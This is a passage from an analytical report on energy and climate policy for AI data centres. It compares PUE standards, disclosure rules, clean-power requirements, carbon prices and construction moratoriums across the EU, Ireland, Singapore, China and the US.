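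A low PUE can't make up for a grid that relies on coal. At China's average carbon intensity of 530 g/kWh, a site with a PUE of 1.2 emits 636 grams for every kilowatt-hour that its computers use. At the EU average, a site with a PUE of 1.6 emits 272 grams. China also set a target for new data centres in the hubs to get over 80% of their electricity from green sources, and meeting it would cut emissions much more than meeting the PUE limits.

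The EU may follow with its own standards. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the Commission wants minimum standards for new and existing sites. According to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a public consultation runs until 14 December 2026 and the Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027. A 24-month study supporting the proposal began in early 2026, so the proposal is due before the study ends.

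The Commission estimates that lowering a site's PUE from 1.6, roughly the European average, to 1.2 would cut its electricity use by 25%. But the EU expects its data centre capacity to grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW in 2030. If electricity use otherwise grew in line with capacity, it would rise by 75% even with that improvement at every site.

### Two data centres with the same PUE

PUE doesn't measure how much work the computers do, so a limit on it can favour a site that does less computing with the same electricity. Suppose three data centres each use 115 GWh a year. Sites A and B have the same PUE, but A's chips need 2 kWh for 10<sup>18</sup> operations, while B's newer chips need 0.8 kWh, which is about the difference between Google's TPU v5e and its successor. Site C has the same chips as B, but its building is badly cooled, which raises its PUE.

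| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.95 |
| EU grade | A | A | G |
| Electricity used by computers (GWh) | 100 | 100 | 59 |
| Operations per year | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 12.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Total electricity per 10<sup>18</sup> operations (kWh) | 2.3 | 0.92 | 1.56 |

Site B does two and a half times as much work as Site A on the same electricity, yet both get a grade of A. Even Site C, with the worst possible grade, does nearly 50% more work than Site A. A PUE limit of 1.3 would force Site C to improve its cooling, which would be worthwhile, but would require no changes at Site A. The same problem would arise if Sites A and B had identical chips and Site A left many of them idle.

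Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the EU label for omitting the efficiency of computing equipment. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and consider adding a measure of this efficiency and audits of the reported data.

Such a measure is hard to design because data centres don't all produce the same thing. Counting operations favours chips that do many simple calculations at low precision, while counting tokens favours small models that may give poor answers. A regulator could more easily require operators to report how heavily they use their accelerators and how much power idle ones draw. Those figures would reveal waste without the regulator having to compare a chatbot's work with a weather forecast.

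A limit on PUE may also fail to reduce a site's total electricity use. With a PUE of 1.5, a data centre with a 100 MW grid connection can power 67 MW of computers. Lowering the PUE to 1.2 raises that to 83 MW. A company short of power would probably use the difference to run more chips, and so do 25% more computing with the same emissions. The standard would still help if the company then needed fewer data centres elsewhere.

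### Reporting in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's reporting scheme. In 2024 Senator Edward Markey introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which would have ordered a government study and set up a voluntary reporting system. Congress did not pass the bill before the term ended. Official national estimates, such as the one by Smith and colleagues, still rely on models and assumptions.

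California's SB 253 requires large companies that do business in the state to publish their emissions. The first reports, on Scope 1 and 2, were due in August 2026, and Scope 3 follows in 2027. The law applies to the largest technology companies, including those based elsewhere, but most of them already published these figures. It could reveal more about companies that didn't, including AI developers with over $1 billion in revenue. Companies will report totals for the whole company, so the reports can't show how much one data centre or model emits.

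### The Antalya pledge

*This climate problem isn’t on the UN agenda* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that data centres were not on the formal agenda at COP31 because no country had proposed them. UN climate talks have formally addressed the subject only once, in the 2023 agreement, in a paragraph mainly about AI's potential to help. Negotiators work by consensus, so adding a contentious subject can take years.

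Data centres are still subject to national climate targets even if they are left off the agenda. Kaveh Guilanpour of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a think tank, told Schonhardt that a country may use more energy for data centres but must then find savings elsewhere to meet its target. This is a good reason not to negotiate a separate limit for one industry, if countries take their targets seriously. But the United States, where most of the gas plants for data centres described earlier are planned, has withdrawn from the UN climate process.

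Turkey, the host, therefore launched the Antalya pledge outside the formal negotiations. Its four areas are clean infrastructure, responsible design and purchasing, measurement, and support for climate uses of AI. COP31 introduces the suggested actions in each area with "for example by", so signatories can choose which to take. Governments can also tick further commitments in an annex, such as progressively requiring AI infrastructure to run on low-emission power. Neither the main text nor these options set targets for emissions or electricity use.

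The ITU (2026), the UN technology agency that launched the pledge with Turkey, says yearly tracking until 2030 will ensure accountability. But the pledge invites signatories to review their collective progress, which would let a company that did nothing benefit from the efforts of others. The ITU's new guidelines for measuring AI's environmental impact may be more useful, because they could give companies and governments a common method.

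Those who endorsed the COP31 AI pledge at its launch also made 271 commitments, according to *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reports 90 endorsements, including nine countries, while other reports give a total of 80. South Korea was the only large user of AI among the countries, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse the pledge. The pledge is open for signatures until COP32 at the end of 2027.

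### Does publishing the figures change behaviour?

Supporters of disclosure think managers may notice waste once they have to measure it, customers and investors may prefer cleaner companies, and governments may write better rules. Fengqi You, an energy systems researcher at Cornell University, told Borenstein and McDermott that nobody can manage environmental impacts effectively without reliable measurements and disclosure.

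Research on other industries suggests that disclosure rules reduce emissions modestly. Since 2013, companies listed on the main UK stock market have had to publish their emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared them with similar European companies that did not face the rule. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Both groups were already subject to the EU's carbon market, so the study doesn't show what disclosure would achieve where emitting carbon costs nothing.

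If disclosure had the same effect on data centres everywhere, it would cut their emissions by about 24 million tonnes in 2030, when the IEA projects they will emit roughly 300 million tonnes. That cut is about equal to one year's growth in emissions under the same projection.

By 2017, over 90% of the fridges and washing machines sold in the EU had an energy label grade of A+ or better, and the Commission later had to make the scale stricter. The labels are often cited as a success, but the EU had also banned the least efficient models, so the labels can't explain all of the improvement. Shoppers see the label on a fridge before they buy it and then pay for the electricity it uses. Chatbot users see no such label, aren't billed for the electricity, and can't tell which data centre handled their request.

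Large customers and lenders are better able to use the data centre label. A government buying cloud services could require an A grade, and a bank could offer cheaper loans to sites with good grades. Linklaters expects the label to influence public purchasing, green finance and assessments under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. These uses could give operators a stronger reason to improve than public opinion does, but they would reward only low PUE and low water use, because the label grades nothing else.

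Judging by technology companies' own history, disclosure alone is unlikely to reduce emissions much. Google has published environmental reports for over a decade, and its emissions still rose sharply. They might have risen faster without the reports, but the commercial reasons to build more data centres outweighed the effect of publishing the figures.

Governments can act on unpublished figures. EU countries have access to the energy data that data centres on their territory report, and could use it to decide where to expand the grid or which sites to inspect. They will first have to find the data centres that haven't reported and make them do so.

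## Would clean-power requirements, carbon prices or limits on construction reduce emissions?

Requiring new data centres to pay for new clean power would probably cut emissions more reliably than a carbon price or a local construction ban, provided the power is generated on the same grid at roughly the time the data centres use it. At typical levels, a carbon price hardly changes how much computing companies buy, but it can change which power plants supply the electricity. Local bans often move data centres elsewhere, sometimes to dirtier grids, instead of preventing them from being built. Ireland already has a clean-power rule for new data centres. The US Congress has passed none of these measures, and federal agencies are removing limits on power-plant emissions.

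### Ireland's rule for new connections

Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use grew from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the CRU, the country's energy regulator. In December 2025 it published a new policy that applies to every new data centre application. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the criteria for sites with a connection above 10 MVA, or roughly 10 MW:

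- The developer must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the site's maximum demand.
- New renewable plants in Ireland must generate at least 80% as much electricity as the site uses in a year.
- The grid companies must consider whether the local grid has room.

A data centre drawing a constant 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year, so its developer would need about 700 GWh of new renewable power. Generating that much would take about 270 MW of onshore wind farms running at an average of 30% of capacity. Power from plants that have ever had a state support contract doesn't count.

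The policy has three weaknesses. First, developers have six years to comply, and Matheson (2026), an Irish law firm, explains that the period starts only when the site gets its power. At 250 g/kWh, the 100 MW site could emit up to 1.3 million tonnes before the full requirement applied. Second, the backup generation can burn gas, which adds little to emissions if the plant runs only when the grid is short of power, but a lot if it runs all year. Third, developers have to match the 80% over a year, not hour by hour.

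It is too early to measure the policy's results, since the grid companies had until the end of March 2026 just to publish their application process. The renewable requirement surprised Matheson because the CRU had left it out of its proposal ten months earlier. In *Ireland's new Large Energy Users (LEUs) connection policy* (2026), A&L Goodbody expects the policy to encourage investment in renewables and storage, as well as in plants that can run on demand.

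### The Clean Cloud Act

In April 2025, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced a bill that would charge for emissions from data centres and cryptocurrency mines with more than 100 kW of computing equipment. Whitehouse told Axios (2025) that the bill was "a marker for where this industry needs to be".

The *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give each region a baseline equal to its grid's carbon intensity. The baseline would fall by 11 percentage points a year from 2027 and reach zero in 2035. Utilities would pay a fee on emissions above the baseline, starting at $20 a tonne and rising by $10 a year plus inflation. They could recover the money only from data centres and cryptomining facilities, not from households. A data centre with its own power plant would pay the fee directly.

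The table shows the fee, before inflation, for a 100 MW data centre on a grid that stays at 350 g/kWh.

| Year | Fee per tonne | Baseline (g/kWh) | Fee per MWh | Fee per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $20 | 350 | $0 | $0 |
| 2027 | $30 | 312 | $1.20 | $1 million |
| 2030 | $60 | 196 | $9.20 | $8 million |
| 2035 | $110 | 0 | $38.50 | $34 million |

The operator of an on-site turbine emitting 600 g/kWh would pay about $5 per MWh from the first year, because the turbine's emissions would already exceed the regional baseline. The bill would therefore discourage the dirtiest on-site plants well before it put much pressure on sites that use the grid.

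Contracts for clean power would reduce the fee only if the power were generated in the same region as the data centre and, from 2028, in the same hour that the data centre used it. The power plant would also generally have to be no more than three years older than the data centre, or be one that would otherwise close. Most new contracts with existing dams and reactors would therefore not lower the fee.

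For the rest of a site's grid power, the bill uses the utility's average mix, which can leave out the extra gas the utility burns to meet new demand. Charging for marginal emissions instead would require an estimate that is much harder to defend in a dispute over the charge.

The Senate bill has not left committee. Neither has a House version introduced in November 2025, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

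### Annual or hourly rules

Whether companies must match their electricity use with clean power every hour or only over a year makes a large difference to emissions. Jesse Jenkins and colleagues at Princeton University compared the two rules in a model of the power system. Annual matching barely lowered long-run emissions, because companies mostly signed contracts with cheap wind and solar plants that developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching lowered emissions but cost more, because companies also had to pay for storage or for plants that run at night.

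The extra cost depends on how strict the rule is. Iegor Riepin and Tom Brown of the Technical University of Berlin found that a European company could match 90% to 95% of its electricity use with clean power hour by hour for slightly more than the cost of annual matching. The last few per cent were expensive with existing wind, solar and battery technology. A rule requiring 90% would avoid most of that expense.

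AI companies could afford a much higher premium for hourly matching. An accelerator that draws 1.4 kW all year uses about 12.3 MWh. If hourly matching added $30 per MWh, running the chip would cost about $370 more a year. Renting the same chip costs $13,000 to $26,000 a year at Epoch AI's prices.

The time needed to build clean power is a more serious objection to a clean-power requirement than the cost. Batteries and solar farms need grid connections, and new reactors are years away, so a strict rule could delay data centres or send them to places without such a rule. Ireland addresses this by letting data centres open before they comply. A shorter grace period, with a fee for each year of non-compliance, would keep most of that advantage and lower emissions between opening and compliance.

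### Conditions on tax relief and permits

US states can also attach conditions to tax breaks. The sales-tax exemption that Illinois created in 2019 required a data centre to become carbon neutral or earn a green building certificate within two years of opening. The certificate does very little to reduce emissions from the power plants that supply the building, so a developer could meet the condition without cutting most of the site's emissions. A condition modelled on Ireland's would do much more, and a state could take back the tax break if the wind farms were not built.

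New York is writing rules on how data centres must provide their own power, according to Newsday. Rules like these can protect other customers from shortages and higher bills, but they could raise emissions if developers can comply by using gas engines.

### What a carbon price changes

A carbon price of $50 a tonne would hardly affect demand for AI chips, and few companies would cancel a training run because of it. At 350 g of CO2 per kWh, the electricity for a 1.4 kW accelerator running all year emits 4.3 tonnes, which would add about $215 to its annual cost. That is less than 2% of a year's rent for the chip, which costs tens of thousands of dollars to buy.

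The same carbon price has a much larger effect on the choice of power plant. It adds $20 per MWh to power from a gas plant emitting 400 g/kWh, and $50 to power from a typical coal plant. Suppose a utility can get gas power for $65 per MWh, or a mix of wind, solar and batteries for $75. The utility would choose gas without the carbon price, but the carbon price raises the cost of gas power to $85, which makes the clean mix cheaper.

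A carbon price shifts data centres from gas to clean power only if clean plants are available as quickly as gas plants. A 100 MW data centre holds about 65,000 accelerators, which would rent for $71 million to $142 million a month. If it ran on gas, the carbon price would cost $17.5 million a year. Opening one month earlier with gas would bring in enough rent to pay the carbon price for four to eight years. The price is therefore more likely to influence a utility planning for the next decade than a developer trying to open quickly.

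Singapore's carbon price has had little effect on demand. The country taxes carbon at S$45 a tonne in 2026, which adds about S$18 per MWh to the cost of gas power, and data centre operators still compete for the few sites it offers.

The United States has no federal carbon price, though California, Washington and a group of north-eastern states run their own carbon markets. A carbon price in one state can shift power generation to neighbouring states without one, because the state runs its own gas plants less and imports power instead. Slow Boring's proposed tax on data centres alone might be easier to pass than a general one. But data centres could avoid it by buying up existing clean power, unless it came with a rule on new plants like the Clean Cloud Act's.

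### Data centres under a binding cap

The EU limits emissions from power stations and heavy industry by issuing a fixed number of permits, which companies can trade. Under such a cap, a new data centre mainly raises the price of permits.

If an emissions cap of 100 million tonnes is fully used and new data centres lead power stations to emit 2 million tonnes more, power companies need 2 million more permits. They outbid other buyers, and the permit price rises until factories and other power stations have cut their emissions by 2 million tonnes. Total emissions remain at 100 million tonnes, but steelmakers and households are among those paying for the data centres' emissions, through higher prices.

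The same reasoning applies to Ireland's new wind farms. Burning less gas in Ireland frees permits that a Polish coal plant can use, so the Irish rule may cut Ireland's emissions by more than Europe's. The rule would still lower the permit price, which could help governments agree on a tighter cap.

In practice the EU's cap is less rigid than this. Companies can use permits saved from earlier years, and a reserve cancels some permits when too many are in circulation, so extra demand can change total emissions somewhat. The cap also doesn't cover chip factories in Taiwan or small backup generators.

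The main doubt about relying on a cap is whether governments would keep to it. The EU's 2023 reform set its cap to fall each year by 4.3% of a fixed base amount, and by 4.4% from 2028. If data centres helped push permit prices very high, governments would come under pressure to issue more permits. If they did so, the added demand from data centres would raise emissions despite the cap. Clean-power rules for data centres would reduce that pressure, so they remain useful alongside a cap.

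A carbon market without a fixed cap does much less to prevent new data centres from raising total emissions. China's national market, for example, has issued permits in proportion to the electricity each plant generates, so plants receive more permits when demand rises.

### The pauses in Singapore and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because it was worried about their use of land and power. It resumed in 2022 with a competition for limited capacity, and in 2023 it chose four bidders to share about 80 MW. It has since offered more capacity. In a second round, which opened in December 2025, it asks bidders to get at least half of their power from approved green sources.

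During Singapore's pause, data centres multiplied in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Land and power are cheaper there, so some would have come anyway. Malaysia gets over 40% of its electricity from coal, while Singapore's comes almost entirely from gas. If generating electricity emits roughly 600 g/kWh in Malaysia and 400 g/kWh in Singapore, moving a 100 MW data centre from Singapore to Johor would raise its emissions from about 350,000 to 526,000 tonnes a year.

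Ireland's restrictions began in November 2021, when the energy regulator, the CRU, told the grid companies to connect a data centre only if doing so suited the needs of the electricity system. The CRU rejected a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry concludes that its connection criteria amounted to one in practice. The criteria affected Dublin the most because the local grid was short of capacity and most of the country's data centres are there.

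Ireland's limits on new data-centre connections did not stop demand from growing, because operators already had contracts for more power than they were using. EirGrid, the national grid operator, expects data centres' use to rise from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034 on existing contracts alone, which would be 31% of the country's demand. A freeze on new connections may take a decade to affect emissions if companies have already reserved this much capacity.

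Both governments replaced their pauses with conditions. Philip Lee, another Irish law firm, calls the 2025 policy "a reset of the bargain between the digital economy and the electricity system". The pauses may have helped bring about these conditions, because developers who cannot build at all have more reason to accept a requirement for new wind farms.

### American moratoriums

Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, but Congress has not passed one. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reports that about a dozen states considered a pause or ban in 2026. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

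New York's legislature passed its own bill on 4 June. *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) describes a one-year halt to permits and measures to protect households. On 14 July, before the legislature had sent her the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a narrower pause of up to a year. *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that the pause will give the state time to prepare an environmental impact statement and common standards.

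The order applies to projects of 50 MW or more and covers only state environmental permits, not local ones, according to MeriTalk SLG. Applications the state had already accepted as complete can go ahead, and sites used mainly for research, teaching, medicine or manufacturing are exempt.

The legislature's bill had not yet reached Hochul on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). The bill's supporters want her to sign it because they consider the order too weak.

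Local voters have gone further, favouring limits on data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Eleven of the 17 full and partial bans were in Ohio. Two of the approved measures, both in Illinois, were only statements of opinion. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to decide on further measures in December.

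These votes are good evidence of public opposition, but they don't establish whether bans reduce emissions. People in a small town may object to noise, water use or higher bills, and a ban can solve those problems for them even if the data centre opens 50 miles away on the same grid and emissions don't fall.

New York's pause matters less for emissions than the publicity suggests. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 MW in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia. New York State has four very large data centres, though developers have applied to build 39 more. The pause would have a larger effect if other states copied it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Inside Climate News that New York often sets trends. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI's supporters worry other states might follow.

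### When does a ban raise emissions?

A ban cuts emissions if nobody builds the blocked data centres anywhere else. If developers build some of them on a dirtier grid, the ban can raise emissions. The break-even point is:

**Share that can move before emissions rise = carbon intensity where the ban applies ÷ carbon intensity where the data centres go**

| Ban applies in | Data centres move to | Break-even share |
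|---|---|---|
| Singapore (400 g/kWh) | Malaysia (600) | 67% |
| Upstate New York (120) | PJM grid, including Virginia (320) | 38% |
| Upstate New York (120) | A site with its own gas engines (740) | 16% |
| PJM grid (320) | A site with its own gas engines (740) | 43% |
| PJM grid (320) | Upstate New York (120) | Emissions cannot rise |

Upstate New York has many dams and some nuclear power, so a ban there could easily raise emissions. If more than three-eighths of the blocked computing moved to the PJM grid, emissions would rise more there than they fell in New York. Unless developers turned to their own gas engines, a ban in Virginia would be much less likely to raise emissions, because most alternatives are no dirtier.

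These shares use average intensities, which probably make the move from New York look worse than marginal emissions would.

How much computing a construction ban moves elsewhere depends on whether the industry is short of chips or of power and building sites. When chips are scarce, as the IEA expects memory chips to be until at least the end of 2027, a company that can't install its chips in New York will probably install them somewhere else. When power and building sites are scarcer than chips, bans in many places at once could leave some chips uninstalled. A single town's ban will therefore have almost no effect on total emissions, while a national moratorium in the United States could have a large one, at least until developers found enough sites abroad.

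Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, similarly argued for statewide standards, because separate rules in every municipality can shift projects from one area to another. Opponents of a pause also object that it costs jobs. Mark McManus, who leads a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Inside Climate News that New York's moratorium would achieve nothing except the loss of well-paid union jobs. A pause that ends in strong clean-power rules would answer some of the climate objection, but workers would still have lost a year of construction.

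### The instruments compared

A 100 MW data centre on a 350 g/kWh grid emits about 307,000 tonnes a year. The table shows how each policy could change total emissions.

| Instrument | Change in emissions (tonnes a year) | Main cost | Risk of relocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual clean-power rule covering 80% | −245,000 if all the plants are additional, −123,000 if half are | Somewhat dearer power | Moderate, if nearby places have no such rule |
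| Hourly rule covering 80% | More likely to reach −245,000 | Storage or plants that run at night | Moderate, and higher if clean power causes delays |
| Carbon price of $50 without a cap | 0 if the power supply stays the same, up to −307,000 if new clean plants replace it | Up to $15 million a year | Low for a national price, higher for one state |
| Binding cap | About 0, because other emitters cut instead | Dearer permits for everyone under the cap | Low within the cap's area |
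| Local ban | −307,000 if nobody builds elsewhere, +342,000 if the site moves and uses gas engines | Lost jobs and tax revenue | High |
| National moratorium | −307,000 if nobody builds abroad, less or even an increase otherwise | Much larger losses of investment | Moderate, because moving abroad is harder |

The clean-power rules have the narrowest range of outcomes. Even if half of the wind farms would have been built anyway, emissions fall by 40%. A developer who moves away to avoid the rules loses the local customers and grid that made the site attractive. The rules still depend on governments checking that the power plants are new.

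### US federal policy

The US federal government, by contrast, is loosening limits on power plant emissions. A 2024 rule would have required existing coal plants and new gas plants to start capturing their carbon dioxide in the next decade (Power Magazine, *EPA Weakening Rules on Power Plant Emissions in Boost for Fossil Fuels*). On 14 September 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed most of that rule and proposed to remove every remaining greenhouse gas standard for power plants.

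The EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* gives the reasons for the repeal as affordable and reliable energy, lower costs for households and industry, and national security. The EPA (2026) put the savings at more than $300 billion in its announcement. Carbon Pulse's *US EPA submits final rule for review to repeal power plant emissions* (2026) connects the repeal to the administration's support for coal and gas as data centres need more power.

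The repeal of the 2024 rule removes a limit that could have greatly reduced emissions from gas plants built to serve AI. A 1 GW plant that emits 2.5 million tonnes a year would emit about 250,000 with 90% carbon capture. Some on-site plants might not have been covered anyway, because the rule applied only to generators able to sell more than 25 MW to the grid.

Environmental and health groups sued within three days, according to Rowe (2026) in *Environmental agencies sue over EPA pollution rule roll back*. Gopal (2026), in *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA's Latest Attempt*, calls the rollback the administration's latest move against limits on climate pollution. The second proposal, on which the EPA held hearings in October, could have a longer-lasting effect. Sources told CBS News that the EPA's action could stop future administrations from regulating these emissions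 (*EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants*). Developers planning a gas plant to run for 30 years therefore have less reason to allow for stricter rules later.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to speed up approval of large data centres and the equipment that powers them. The order listed gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, but not wind or solar. The administration argues that the country needs to build quickly to stay ahead in AI.

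The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between states, is also trying to speed up grid connections. In June 2026, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for data centres and other large users. Its reasons were the AI race, national security and the return of manufacturing, and it said it wanted to protect other customers from extra costs. Emissions are not among the orders' five areas of reform. The orders did not change any rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. But *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

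The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review, and other operators proposed rules on flexible demand and on data centres that bring their own generating capacity, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Like the flexible-demand agreements described earlier, faster connections could lower or raise total emissions.

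PJM had already tried to impose a stronger condition, under which it would sometimes cut power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The plan did not require the new generation to be clean, so its effect on emissions would have depended on what developers built.

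Given FERC's reasoning, state governments are the most likely source of American clean-power requirements before 2029. A state could copy Ireland's approach without slowing connections by letting a data centre open and then giving it a few years to bring new clean plants onto the same grid. But a neighbouring state may offer a connection and a tax break without conditions, so the rule would work better if several states on the same grid adopted it together.
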